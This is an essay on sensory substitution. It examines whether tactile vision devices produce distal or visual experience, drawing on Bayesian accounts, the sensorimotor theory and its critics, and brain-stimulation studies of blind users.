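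Gapenne draws a distinction that the term "distal attribution" obscures. A person may realise that a sensation has a cause *distinct* from her own actions without experiencing that cause as *distant* from her body. Blocking the camera helps her realise that the cause is distinct, because the sound then changes for a reason other than her own head movements, but she can't tell from this alone how far away anything is.

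The result counts against the idea that a link with one's own movements is enough, at least in a first session. It is weaker evidence about Guarniero or the users with 40 hours of practice, who may have needed that time for their experience to change. The ratings also measured what participants believed about the device, which may not match what they heard. Someone could work out that the sound came from a camera and still hear only noise, or hear something "out there" and choose the wrong explanation of the electronics.

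### Briscoe's causal inference

A fixed camera deprives the user of control over the camera and information about where it is pointing. Hurley and Noë attribute the difference in experience to the loss of control. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, attributes it to the loss of that information and of the evidence that control provides about what is causing the vibration.

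Briscoe starts from the Bayesian theory of perception, on which the brain unconsciously works out the most probable cause of the stimulation it receives. By default, the brain attributes vibration against the back to an object touching the back, and light reaching the eyes to a scene at a distance. Distal attribution occurs when the brain stops attributing the vibration to contact and attributes it to a scene at a distance instead.

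Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Let T be the hypothesis that something is merely touching the skin, D the hypothesis that the vibration comes from a distant scene, and s the stimulation. Then:

P(D | s) / P(T | s) = [P(s | D) / P(s | T)] × [P(D) / P(T)].

The last term is the odds on a distant scene before considering the evidence, and for touch those odds are very low. If the camera is fixed, the stimulation is about equally likely on either hypothesis, so the first term on the right is close to one and the odds stay low. If the user turns the camera and the pattern slides across her back in step, the stimulation is much more likely on D than on T, because turning a camera does not normally move an object pressing on one's back. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each sweep of the camera multiplies them by ten. Three sweeps make the hypotheses equally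 likely, and two more make D 100 times as likely as T.

This would explain why the brain attributes the stimulation to something beyond the skin, but not how it locates the object. The pattern on the user's back specifies where things are relative to the camera. To locate an object relative to her own body, she must also keep track of the camera's position. People who move the camera themselves can do this using their commands to their muscles and the felt position of their hands or head. Briscoe thinks control matters mainly for this reason, and that a user could in principle get the same information without making the movements herself.

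Joshua Siegle and William Warren tested people with a much simpler device. A light sensor on the index finger turned on a single vibrating motor on the back only when the finger pointed at a light. By sweeping an arm back and forth, people learned to judge the light's distance along a track of nearly two metres. A single point of vibration has no shape or layout, so they had to combine the vibration with the felt direction of the arm. This supports Briscoe's claim that the position of the sensor matters, but it doesn't show that self-produced movement is unnecessary, because the participants moved their own arms.

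For that, Briscoe relies on an analogy with prisms. People who wear prisms that shift everything to one side misreach at first and then adapt. In a series of experiments from 1958 onwards, Richard Held and Alan Hein had some people move a visible hand along an arc in time with a metronome, while an experimenter moved other people's hands at the same rate. Only those who moved their own hands adapted, and Held concluded that self-produced movement was necessary. But experiments in the following decade showed that people also adapted when someone else moved them, and that some adapted without moving at all, provided the mismatch between where the hand looked and where it felt was conspicuous. Movement helped because it gave people more precise information about that mismatch.

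The prism studies are good evidence that an effect can seem to depend on action when it really depends on information. But people wearing prisms already see objects at a distance and only have to correct their direction. Someone in the vibrating chair has to stop experiencing an object on the skin and start experiencing one in the room, and that change could depend on action even though the correction does not. A direct test would use a motor to move the camera and the user's head together, so that the user felt where the camera was pointing without controlling it. If objects still came to seem "out there", Briscoe would be right that control is unnecessary.

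Even so, his account would not settle what the resulting experience is like, because an experience of an object across the room could have a tactile or a visual character.

### Moving the stimulator

If practised users perceive the object and not the vibration, it should matter little which patch of skin vibrates. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues used arrays on the back, the abdomen and the thigh. Researchers have often repeated that a trained user can switch from one place to another without losing the skill, but for decades nobody tested this properly.

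In *Perceptual Learning*, Gabriel Arnold and Malika Auvray (2014) studied how people learn to recognize letters that vibrators trace on the belly, thigh and shin. They tested people on all three places, trained them on only one, and then tested all three again. People improved as much on the untrained places as on the trained one, whether or not the places were next to each other. A comparison group that took both tests without training improved less, so practice with the test does not explain the whole gain.

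Bilal, Bongers and Jacobs (2026), in *Specificity and flexibility in sensory substitution*, studied a smaller change in a task that involved action. Fifty-eight blindfolded students reached for Lego blocks while wearing a glove with a motor on the index finger and another on the thumb. A motor vibrated only when its finger pointed at the block from within 45 centimetres, and the vibration grew stronger as the finger came closer. If d is the distance in centimetres, the signal as a percentage of its maximum was:

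V = 40 + 60 × ((45 − d) / 45)³.

The signal was therefore 40 per cent at the edge of the range, about 48 per cent halfway in, and 100 per cent at the block. Half the students practised with only the index finger vibrating and half with both, for 48 trials each. Everyone tried both arrangements before and after the practice.

Both groups got better at both arrangements. After practice they did equally well with two vibrating fingers, but with one vibrating finger, the group that had practised that arrangement succeeded about 10 percentage points more often, so the transfer was large but incomplete. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice, because no group took the tests without practising.

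Bilal and colleagues suggest that the students learned a geometrical relation that does not depend on the number of fingers. Suppose a fingertip at the origin points at the block along a line of slope m₁, and a fingertip at (x₂, y₂) points at it along a line of slope m₂. The block is where the lines cross:

X = (y₂ − m₂x₂) / (m₁ − m₂), Y = m₁X.

The two directions can come from two fingers at once or from one finger at two moments, and the answer is the same. The researchers compare this with studies in which people swing a rod they cannot see and judge its length. People can do this with a hand, a foot or the head, and practice with one limb improves their judgments with others. The glove experiment tested a much narrower kind of flexibility, because the index finger vibrated in both arrangements and the thumb belongs to the same hand.

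Transfer shows that what people learn is not tied to one set of nerve endings. This fits the idea that the experiences at different places share a content, such as the shape of a letter or the position of a block, but it does not establish that they also share a character. Most people can recognise a word in print or in handwriting, even though the two look different. Similarly, someone could recognise a letter equally well on the belly and the shin while experiencing it differently at each place. Tests of recognition and grasping measure what the person can do with the information, so they would not detect a felt medium that made no difference to performance.

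Transfer within touch also cannot show whether the experience has stopped being tactile, since every site in these studies was on the skin. But it does provide pairs of experiences within a single sense that plausibly have the same content, and representationalists and defenders of the middle position should both expect the experiences in each pair to be alike. To test this, an experimenter would have to train people until the vibration faded as it did for Guarniero, switch the array from back to abdomen, and ask whether the object itself seemed different.

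## Does tactile vision become visual?

Beginners in the vibrating chair describe buzzing on their backs, while practised users describe objects on a table. The practised users may have acquired something like visual experience, or they may have learned to use touch in an unusual way. Hurley and Noë argued in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003) that the experience becomes like seeing. Ned Block replied the same year that it remains tactile, and Jesse Prinz agreed with Block in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006).

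If the experience still felt tactile after training, its tactile character would look like a residual quality. A change to a visual character would instead suggest that neither the skin nor the part of the brain that normally processes signals from it determines what an experience is like.

### The same nerves and a different experience

Activity in one area of the cortex normally comes with visual experience, and activity in another with tactile experience. Hurley and Noë think that nothing about the cells themselves explains why it is this way round. They look for the explanation in how brain, body and surroundings interact when a person moves, and tactile vision is one of their main examples. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

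1. Before and after training, the device stimulates the skin, and the skin sends signals to the somatosensory cortex, which normally handles touch.
2. The device adds a link outside the body, through which distant objects affect the skin by way of a camera.
3. After training, users report experiences that are less like touch and more like sight.
4. The stimulated skin and the active area of cortex therefore can't be all that determines what an experience is like, because they have stayed the same.
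5. The new link is not enough either, because people who do not control the camera report only sensations on the skin.
6. People who do control the camera learn how the stimulation depends on their own movements, and it depends on them in ways that are typical of sight. This practical knowledge explains the change.

Tactile vision shares other sensorimotor contingencies with sight besides looming and the shift when the user turns. Walking around an object brings its far side into view, and a nearer object can block a farther one. When someone touches things by hand, by contrast, a cup doesn't feel larger as the hand gets closer to it, and the hand can reach behind a box to feel what the box would hide from the eyes.

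Scans that Hurley and Noë themselves cite complicate the claim about the nerves. People blind from an early age had activity in the visual cortex while reading Braille, so signals from a blind user's back may reach the visual cortex before any training with the camera. The argument can still hold if training does not change the signals' route, but only scans from before and after training could show that. The last two steps also face Briscoe's objection that users may need information about where the camera is pointing, but not control over it.

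The argument depends mostly on the claim that the experience becomes more like sight. Hurley and Noë support it by noting that users, like people who see, perceive objects at a distance, from one side, with some objects hiding others. A representationalist would call these similarities in content. They show that the user's experience presents the world in some of the ways that sight does, which Block and Prinz can accept. Hurley and Noë at first claim only that the experience is *like* vision in its structure, and the similarities support this. But they soon ask what makes the experience visual, which assumes the stronger claim that it is.

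Hurley and Noë also argue that their explanation is more satisfying than one that mentions only the brain. Even if we know that a certain brain area is active when we see, we still want to know why activity there should go with seeing and not with hearing. They think no such question remains once we know that seeing involves things that expand as we approach and vanish when we close our eyes. But tactile vision is a poor example for them, because we know that objects loom and block one another in it, and it still makes sense to ask whether using it feels like sight or like touch.

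### O'Regan's version

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan, who developed the sensorimotor theory with Noë, makes a bolder prediction. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) argue in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness* that feeling a sponge's softness means knowing, in a practical way, that it will yield when pressed. No detector in the fingertips signals softness. They distinguish the senses in the same way. A person is seeing if her stimulation changes greatly when she blinks, and hearing if blinking makes no difference but turning her head changes the balance between her ears.

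If the laws linking movement and stimulation are what make an experience visual, then signals from the skin or ears should produce visual experience whenever they obey the laws of sight and the brain can pick up those laws. O'Regan and colleagues add that the more closely a device follows the laws of sight, the more its users should feel that they are seeing. The table shows some of the laws they list for sight and hearing. The last column follows from how a tactile device with a head-mounted camera would work.

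| Movement | Sight | Hearing | Tactile device with a head-mounted camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Large change | No change | No change |
| Moving the eyes | The image shifts | No change | No change |
| Turning the head | The image shifts | The balance between the ears changes | The pattern slides across the skin |
| Moving forward | The image expands | The sound gets louder | The pattern expands |

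The device resembles sight when the user moves her head or body, but not when she moves her eyes or eyelids. On O'Regan's theory, her experience should therefore be partly visual. It is hard to say how visual, because the theory doesn't specify how much each law matters. O'Regan and colleagues also acknowledged in 2005 that nobody had systematically analysed the laws that existing devices provide. Until someone does, almost any user's report will fit the prediction.

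A better test would compare two versions of one device. One would have an eye tracker, so that the picture on the skin shifted with the user's gaze and vanished when she blinked. If O'Regan is right, practised users should find this version more like seeing than the ordinary one, even though both stimulate the same skin with much the same pictures. If the eye tracker improved users' accuracy but did not change what the experience was like, that would count against him.

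### Block's and Prinz's replies

Block holds that the experience can stay tactile while giving the user information about where things are. Touch normally conveys spatial facts, as when someone feels the rim of a cup, so spatial content is not evidence that an experience has become visual. The camera merely lets touch convey facts about objects that are out of reach.

Prinz accepts that training changes how people respond. A trained user steps around an obstacle when the device stimulates her torso, instead of tensing her stomach. But he denies that behaving like someone who sees is good evidence of visual experience. We can feel a surface through the tip of a cane, feel the texture of a road through a moving car, and sense from the heat how close we are to a flame. In each case we learn about something beyond the skin, and the experience is plainly tactile. Prinz adds that we can learn from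 an alarm that there is smoke without smelling it, and that if someone had never been able to smell, training her to respond to alarms would not give her the smell of smoke.

These examples refute the idea that getting information normally supplied by one sense is enough to produce that sense's kind of experience. They are weaker evidence against Hurley and Noë, who say that the stimulation must also depend on movement in the right way. Someone with a cane feels a wall only when the cane touches it, and the wall does not seem to grow as she walks towards it. A smoke alarm gives no impression of the smoke's shape or of what lies behind it. Hurley and Noë would therefore expect the experience to be tactile with the cane and auditory with the alarm. To refute them, Prinz needs an example in which stimulation depends on movement as it does in sight but the experience is still clearly tactile.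 Tactile vision may be one, but it is disputed whether the experience it produces is tactile.

Prinz's best guess is that users automatically infer the location of objects from what they feel. He would not trust users who called the experience visual, because those who once saw may be adding remembered images and those blind from birth cannot compare it with sight.

This makes it very hard for any user's testimony to support Hurley and Noë, but testimony can still be useful. A person blind from birth has known touch all her life, so she can say whether the new experience feels like touch. If she said it did not, that would count against the dominance view, although it wouldn't show that the experience was visual. Guarniero's report that the sensations no longer seemed to be on his back is some evidence of this kind, but it is limited because where a sensation seems to be is only one aspect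 of what it is like.

Prinz's other objection is that even if the experience did become visual, movement might cause the change without being part of what the new experience consists in. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, illustrates the view he opposes with a photographer who carries a camera to a good vantage point. Carrying the camera affects what appears in the photograph but is not part of it. Prinz thinks movement relates to vision in much this way. His own example is the McGurk effect, in which watching a speaker's lips changes the speech sound people hear, yet nobody concludes that hearing consists partly in seeing.

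### The same dispute about reversing goggles

Hurley and Noë support their interpretation of tactile vision with a case that involves only sight. In 1962 the psychologist James Taylor described a man who wore goggles that swapped left and right. At first, moving his head made the world seem to swing around him, and his right hand looked as if it were on his left. Taylor reported that after long training, things on the left looked as if they were on the left again. The change came piecemeal. After a lot of cycling, the man saw buildings on the correct side, but the writing on their signs was still reversed. The writing looked normal only after he had practised reading.

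The goggles don't change the path from eye to brain, just as the vibrating chair doesn't change the path from skin to brain. If Taylor was right, learning to do new things can change what a person's experience is like.

The psychologist Charles Harris argued that the wearer's vision does not change. On his account, the right hand comes to *feel* as if it is on the left, where it appears to be, and the reversed scene becomes familiar, as mirror writing does with practice. Prinz agrees. He says that people who comb their hair in front of a mirror learn to move their hands correctly, but the reflection still looks as if it is in front of them. Scholars who are used to Leonardo da Vinci's backwards handwriting still see it as backwards.

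Hurley and Noë reply that if someone wearing the goggles can do everything a person with normal vision can, and things seem normal to him, his experience is no longer reversed. They present this as a prediction of their theory and concede that it would be hard to check, so someone who already doubts the theory has little reason to accept it. Harris, Prinz, Hurley and Noë could agree on everything the wearer does and disagree only about whether his visual experience has changed or he has become used to the old one. The same problem arises for users of tactile vision.

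### When the sensations on the back return

Hurley and Noë accept that a trained user may still feel the vibration if she attends to her back, but they say she now also feels the presence of objects around her. Feeling the vibration therefore doesn't show what her experience of the objects is like. Block takes these sensations as a reason to think the whole process is still tactile.

It matters whether the sensations go away when users stop attending to them. In *Beyond vision*, Deroy and Auvray describe two possibilities. The sensations may merge into the experience of the object, so that the user no longer feels them separately, or they may remain in the background while she attends to something else. The second possibility suits Block better, because tactile sensations would then always accompany the experience of the object. Deroy and Auvray think that researchers have underestimated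 this possibility and that it is hard to test. Asking a user whether she can feel the vibration directs her attention to it, so her answer does not show whether she felt it before the question.

How users experience the sensations is also evidence about whether they infer the object from the vibration. The philosopher Peter Ross compared using the devices to seeing that a stove is hot by seeing that it is red. Deroy and Auvray object that a person who sees the heat in this way still sees the red, whereas trained users of the devices stop noticing the sounds or vibrations unless they make a special effort. They also report that people using a simple tactile device did worse when told to attend to the stimulation than when told to attend to its distant source. If users worked out where an object was from what they felt on their skin, attending to the skin should have helped.

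This result is good evidence against a conscious inference, but Prinz suggested an automatic one. Attention can disrupt automatic skills, as when a fluent typist starts thinking about her fingers. So the result fits Prinz's account just as well as it fits an account on which users perceive the object directly.

In *Enactive Vision*, Myin and Degenaar argue that critics of the sensorimotor theory have misunderstood what it predicts. A sensory substitution device gives the skin new ways of responding to the world, but the old ones remain. A trained user still knows how touch works, so her experience should combine the old and the new and keep some tactile quality.

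The stimulation in the chair can follow the laws of both touch and vision. When the user leans forward, the pins press less firmly on her back, as any touching object would. When she turns the camera, the pattern moves as a visual scene would. Which set of laws she notices may depend on what she is doing. But Myin and Degenaar's prediction of some change and some continuity rules out very little unless they say in advance which qualities should change and how much. For example, they might predict that the tactile quality would fade in a user whose back never moved against the pins, since the laws of touch would then have little effect on what she felt.

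### Two uses of "dominance" and "deference"

When an area of cortex receives signals from a new source, Hurley and Noë say that it *dominates* if the experience keeps its old character and *defers* if the character changes to match the new source.

Dominance occurs in some people who have lost an arm. Signals from the face spread into the neighbouring brain area that used to serve the arm, and a touch on the face then feels like a touch on the missing arm as well. Blind Braille readers are an example of deference, because experiments with magnetic stimulation suggest that activity in their visual cortex contributes to tactile experience.

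Tactile vision did not fit these definitions, because no area of cortex receives signals from a new part of the body. Hurley and Noë therefore extended "deference" to cover it. They say the touch area defers when its activity takes on a visual character because of the new link between the skin and distant objects.

Deroy and Auvray, among others, use the same words for the substituting and substituted senses. The two uses match for tactile vision but not for Braille.

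| Case | Area of cortex in question | What the experience is like | Term for the cortex | Term for the senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braille reading by people blind from an early age | Visual | Like touch | Deference | Dominance |
| Tactile vision according to Hurley and Noë | Touch | Like sight | Deference | Deference |
| Tactile vision according to Block and Prinz | Touch | Like touch | Dominance | Dominance |

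Braille is evidence that touch can stay tactile even when it involves the visual cortex. Confusing the two uses would make it look like evidence that touch can become visual. Braille also supports Hurley and Noë's more general claim that the location of brain activity does not by itself determine what an experience is like. Block and Prinz can accept that claim without accepting Hurley and Noë's account of tactile vision.

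Hurley and Noë expect the cortex to defer whenever people can explore how the new signals depend on their movements. They explain the phantom arm by noting that an experimenter strokes the patient's face, so the patient's own movements play no part. They predict that the feeling in the missing arm would fade if patients stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror. They admit that synaesthesia is harder to explain. Some people see colours when they hear words, and scans show activity in an area that normally handles colour. These people have explored the world since childhood, but the colours persist. Hurley and Noë suggest that the colours may have few connections with the rest of perception, but say they have not worked out an explanation.

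### Which sense is it?

Another approach to the dispute is to ask what distinguishes the senses, then see where tactile vision belongs. In 1962 the philosopher Paul Grice discussed four possible criteria: the properties a sense makes us aware of, the character of its experiences, the physical stimuli it responds to, and the organ it uses. Malika Auvray and Erik Myin applied all four to sensory substitution in *From Sensory Substitution to Sensorimotor Extension* (2009), and added three from later writers.

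The properties that users perceive do not clearly show which sense they are using. Deroy and Auvray note that we can also perceive distance by hearing and shape by touch, so neither property belongs only to sight. Perceiving shape *at* a distance is more distinctive of vision, and tactile vision seems to provide it. But users do not perceive colour. An engineer could add a code for it, but Deroy and Auvray doubt that touch or hearing has enough dimensions to convey everything we see at once.

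The character of the experience would be the most relevant criterion for deciding whether tactile vision is visual, but it is also the one we know least about. To apply it, we would already have to know whether the experience is like seeing.

Light entering the camera is not enough to make the user's perception visual, even if we count that light, and not the vibration on the skin, as the stimulus. The philosopher Mark Leon compared the claim that it is enough with saying that people hear with their eyes when they look at an oscilloscope, which turns sound into a picture. Deroy and Auvray add that engineers build these devices to take in light and to convey what sighted people perceive. Counting the devices as visual for that reason only repeats what they are for and doesn't answer the question of how people use them.

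The organ seems to be the skin, unless we count the camera as part of it. Grice's criterion can also include the nerves and brain areas that process the signal, but these are not reliable evidence either. As Kiverstein, Farina and Clark discuss in *Substituting the senses* (2015), areas of sensory cortex can process certain kinds of information whichever sense supplies it. If an area responds to shape from both the eyes and the skin, we can't tell from its activity which sense is at work.

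Auvray and Myin took the criterion of *behavioural equivalence* from the psychologist Michael Morgan. It holds that users of a device count as seeing if they can do what sighted people can do. A related argument is that we classify actions by their goals. Cutting with a knife and with an axe are both cutting, so looking with the eyes and with a device could both be seeing. In practice the equivalence is partial. Deroy and Auvray report that users get around well among widely spaced objects that contrast strongly with their background, but have much more trouble in ordinary cluttered places.

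The philosopher Brian Keeley proposed *dedication*, which concerns whether a creature has a system whose function is to respond to a certain kind of stimulus. The skin of the back did not evolve to respond to pictures, which counts against calling the device a sense of sight. One could answer that months of training might give a part of the body a new function, as learning to read does for the eyes.

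The remaining criterion, from O'Regan and Noë, is *sensorimotor equivalence*. Tactile vision partly meets it because the pattern on the skin changes as the camera moves, much as a visual scene changes as the head moves.

Auvray and Myin accept that several of these criteria seem to favour sight, but they argue that the devices extend perception rather than restore sight. They compare the devices with pen and paper or a calculator. Someone with pen and paper can multiply large numbers that she could not multiply in her head. These tools don't replace a lost faculty, and what she does with them is more than ordinary mental arithmetic. Similarly, a user of tactile vision can do things in a way that neither touch nor sight would have allowed. Deroy and Auvray later developed a related view, that the new skill builds on existing senses without belonging to any of them.

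The comparison with tools explains why the criteria give mixed results, since a new skill need not match an old sense on every point. It explains less about what the experience is like. A pencil greatly extends what people can calculate without giving them a new kind of sensation. A device could likewise extend perception while every experience it produced remained tactile. Auvray and Myin say that the devices transform experience, but this does not follow from the devices extending what people can do, so it needs support from users' reports.

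David Pence (2018) argues in *On the Capacity for Vision Through Sensory Substitution* that the devices provide a kind of vision. He reviews the usual arguments against this view and bases his own case on recent experiments and users' reports of their experience.

Combining experiments with reports is reasonable, since neither is sufficient alone, but they support different conclusions. Experiments can show that perceiving with the device works in the ways vision does, which would be a good reason to call it a visual *process*. Only the reports can show whether it is also like seeing, and Prinz's doubts about them remain.

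### What a classification leaves open

The philosopher Matthew Nudds has suggested that the devices mainly raise questions of terminology. Richard Gray takes the lack of agreement as some support for the view that no fact settles whether users see. Deroy and Auvray reject that conclusion. But even if there is a correct answer, it may not tell us what the user's experience is like.

We could classify tactile vision as vision because light starts the process, or because users can recognise objects at a distance. People could agree that a trained user sees in this sense and still disagree about whether her experience has a tactile quality, because neither criterion depends on what the experience is like. If we instead define seeing partly by what the experience is like, we have to find out what hers is like before we can classify it.

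Representationalists who hold that content alone determines what an experience is like don't need to classify tactile vision as visual or tactile. Hurley and Noë's examples give them little trouble, because an experience of things looming and hiding one another differs in content from an experience of buzzing on the back. The change that Hurley and Noë attribute to practical knowledge could therefore be a change in what the experience represents. Researchers cannot use tactile vision to separate these explanations unless they find a user whose knowledge of the sensorimotor contingencies changed while the content of the experience stayed the same.

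The middle position depends much more on how we classify the senses, because it lets experiences with the same content differ in character only when they belong to different senses. A trained user and a sighted person might have experiences with the same spatial content, with only the user's experience having a tactile quality. The middle position allows this difference if we count the user as touching, but the difference refutes the position if we count her as seeing because her device responds to light. Someone who holds the middle position therefore needs a reason for choosing one criterion for classifying the senses over the others.

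## The tongue display and the visual cortex

If the brain area that processes a signal determined what an experience is like, activity in the visual cortex would feel like seeing, whether it started in the eyes or on the skin. Researchers can test this in blind people, because touch can activate their visual cortex. Much of the evidence comes from the tongue display, which fits in the mouth and takes about a week to learn to use.

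The *tongue display unit* came out of Bach-y-Rita's laboratory and does the same job as the vibrating chair. In the version that *Neural Networks Mediating Perceptual Learning in Congenital Blindness* describes, a webcam on light-tight goggles sends images to a laptop, which converts them into electrical pulses. The pulses reach the tongue through 100 electrodes, each a millimetre wide, in a square two centimetres across. Blind people can use the display to point at obstacles and walk around them. The picture is coarse, however, and *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck* attributes much of the difficulty in recognising patterns to the tongue itself.

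### Touch reaches the visual cortex

In 2005 Maurice Ptito and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they used the display to judge which way a shape was turned. After training, their visual cortex responded to the pulses on their tongues. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* describes a later experiment with geometric shapes, involving eight blind and ten sighted people. In the sighted group, the response in the visual cortex was limited to an area that handles shape by touch as well as by sight. In the blind group it spread much further, into other areas that sighted people use to recognise things by eye. None of the blind people remembered seeing anything, so they were probably not picturing the shapes as a sighted person would.

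A week is too short for new nerve pathways to grow from the touch areas to the visual cortex. In *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain*, Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues (2011) infer that the pathways exist in everyone and that signals from the eyes normally mask them. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* supports this inference. It reports that after sighted volunteers had worn blindfolds for five days, their visual cortex had begun to respond to touch, and that the change was reversible.

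A scan can show that the visual cortex is active when the tongue is stimulated, but not whether that activity contributes to what the person perceives. To find out, researchers have to interfere with the area.

### Stimulating the brain from outside

In *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, or TMS, an experimenter holds a wire coil against the scalp and passes a brief, strong current through it. This creates a magnetic pulse that crosses the skull and sets off electrical activity in the cortex underneath. Researchers can use TMS to disrupt an area while someone performs a task, to see whether the person does worse. They can also stimulate an area while the person is doing nothing and ask what she experiences. A pulse over the visual cortex often makes a sighted person see a flash of light, called a *phosphene*.

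Cohen and colleagues (1997), in *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, used TMS to disrupt reading by touch. Early blind readers felt extra or missing Braille dots and made more mistakes with both Braille and raised Roman letters. The same stimulation did not affect sighted people's ability to identify letters by touch. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes a blind woman who read Braille expertly until a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, after which she could no longer read it.

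These findings show that the visual cortex helps blind people read by touch. Because Cohen's readers were already touching the letters, the findings leave open whether activity there can produce a tactile sensation. To test that, researchers had to stimulate the visual cortex of people who were touching nothing.

In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia* (2006), Kupers, Fumal and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to participants' visual cortex before and after a week of training with the tongue display. Before training, sighted participants saw phosphenes, while blind participants saw no light and felt nothing on the tongue. After training, some of the blind participants felt a brief tingling on the tongue. Its strength, size and position depended on which part of the visual cortex the experimenters stimulated. According to Deroy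 and Auvray, three of the eight participants who had gone blind early and one of the five who had gone blind late reported this tingling. Sighted controls who had trained in blindfolds did just as well with the display, but never felt anything on their tongues from the pulses.

In 2008 the same laboratory looked for the effect in blind people who had spent years reading Braille. Stimulating the visual cortex made some of them feel touch in their fingers. The person who felt it most was also the best reader. Sighted people who did not know Braille saw only phosphenes.

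Kupers and his co-workers concluded that activity in a blind person's visual cortex takes on the character of the signals that now reach it. In Hurley and Noë's terms, the visual cortex defers to touch. The match between training and sensation is impressive, since people who had practised with their tongues felt sensations there, and people who read with their fingers felt them in their fingers. The sighted controls had the same reason to expect a tingle on the tongue but did not report one, which counts against the idea that participants simply felt what they expected.

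The conclusion is still broader than the evidence. Nine of the 13 blind people in the tongue experiment never felt the tingle, so the study shows that activity in the visual cortex can feel like a tingle after training, not that it always does. The pulse may also have affected more than the visual cortex. If nerve pathways connect the visual cortex to the areas for touch, activity can spread between them, and the tingle might depend on the touch areas.

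Even so, the result is a problem for the idea that activity in the visual cortex always feels visual. The pulses stimulated that area directly, but the people who felt their tongues tingle did not see a flash. The result is weaker evidence about what it is like to perceive an obstacle with the display, because a tingle on the tongue is a bodily sensation, and someone could have it without experiencing anything in front of her.

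### Lines on the palm that some people saw

Ortiz, Poch and colleagues in Madrid (2011) obtained what looks like the opposite result in *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*. They trained 18 blind people and ten blindfolded sighted people for an hour a day, five days a week, over three months. Each participant rested a palm on a grid of 1,536 small pins. Once a second, a five-centimetre line of pins vibrated against the skin for about a third of a second. The participant tried to tell whether the line was vertical, horizontal or oblique. There was no camera, and participants had to keep their hands still. By the end, each had felt about 200,000 lines.

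All the groups improved. Before training, the blind participants missed about 15 per cent of the lines and got the direction of another 7 per cent wrong. Afterwards, both figures were below 1 per cent.

In the last three weeks, seven of the blind participants said, without being asked, that they had begun to see flashes of light during the stimulation. The flashes lengthened into lines, which almost always pointed the same way as the line on the palm, and they grew more vivid over time. The researchers then asked these seven to describe the experience in their own words. One said of the line, "I can see it but I do not feel it". Another said he once "completely forgot the tactile sensations" and started to see lights. Four of the seven said that the feeling in the hand had faded or disappeared. The researchers asked the other 11 directly whether they saw anything, and they said no. None of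 the sighted participants reported seeing anything either.

The reports are more credible because they were not answers to a direct question, which can suggest an answer. The people who were asked directly denied seeing anything. The seven also had some basis for calling the experience visual, since all of them had lost their sight after birth and four could still detect some light. That remaining sight cannot explain the lines, because the other three had no light perception.

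The participants' histories differ in a striking way:

| Age at which sight was lost | Participants | Reported seeing lines |
|---|---|---|
| From birth | 4 | 0 |
| 1 to 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 or older | 7 | 1 |

Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the effect may require some early sight, but not too much. In people who saw until adulthood, the visual cortex may have become so specialized for vision that touch can't take it over. The table fits this idea, but the groups are tiny and each of the lower rows has an exception. A woman who went blind at 18 months saw no lines, and a man who went blind at 35 saw them.

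The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp before and after training. Because each electrode picks up signals from many parts of the brain, they used software to estimate where the activity came from. In the seven who saw lines, the strongest activity moved from the sides of the brain to the visual cortex at the back, but there was no shift in the 11 blind people who saw nothing. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that in blind people the experience of seeing is linked to activity in the visual cortex.

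After training, the study's sighted control participants also had strong activity in the visual cortex when the pins touched their palms, but they saw no lines. That activity was therefore not enough to produce a visual experience.

The comparison among the blind participants has weaknesses too. The researchers divided them into groups only after the participants had described their experiences, and they acknowledge that their most important findings come from this later analysis. In the people who saw lights, for example, an early brain response to the line came sooner after training, at about 92 milliseconds instead of 120. But this group had started out slower than the others, and the test of whether the groups changed by different amounts was not statistically significant. The 32 electrodes also show only roughly where activity occurs.

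The most useful finding for philosophers may be the change that individual people described. The pins did the same thing from the first week to the last, and the person could tell the line's direction throughout, but at first she felt the line and later she saw it. This comes close to a pair of experiences with the same content but different character, which would refute representationalism.

However, the content was probably not the same. People described the lines they saw as white, grey or luminous, and one said they were on a dark screen. A line felt by touch is on the palm and has no brightness. Both experiences represent the line's direction, but they differ in much else that they represent, so a representationalist can explain the change in character by the change in content.

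The lights may also not have been a way of perceiving the pins. Ortiz and colleagues compare them to synaesthesia, and on that view touch triggered a second, visual experience that matched it. This would be an unusual case because the feeling of touch faded, whereas people with synaesthesia who see colours when they hear words still hear the words. The touch may have faded because people often stop noticing one thing when something more vivid appears.

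### Why some people see and others feel

People's history of sight might explain the difference between the two sets of results. Most of the people who felt their tongues tingle had gone blind early, and all the people who saw lines had once been able to see. A brain that has learned to use its visual cortex for seeing might continue to produce visual experience when the input comes from touch, whereas one that never learned this might use the same area for touch.

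A woman who lost her sight to a disease of the retina is a clear example of the first possibility. Breedlove and Dowdle (2024), in *Topographic mapping of visual sensations in a completely blind individual*, report that she sees the things she touches. If she picks up a mug, she sees a mug, whether she wants to or not, and keeps seeing it for as long as she takes it to be in front of her. The researchers had her move a wedge and a bar to different positions while she lay in a scanner. In sighted people, neighbouring parts of a scene activate neighbouring parts of the visual cortex. The same kind of map appeared in her brain, although the information about the objects' positions came from her hands and arms.

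Imagining something can also activate the visual cortex, so the map does not prove that she was seeing rather than imagining. Breedlove and Dowdle say her experiences differ from imagery because they are definite and involuntary. Either way, her case shows that touch signals can lead to experiences that a person who remembers sight describes as visual.

Earlier scans also suggest that past vision matters. *Tactile perception recruits functionally related visual areas in the late-blind* (2006) reports that an area that normally responds to the sight of faces became active when people who had gone blind late touched a doll's face, and an area for visual motion became active when objects moved across their skin. The researchers saw neither effect in people blind from birth.

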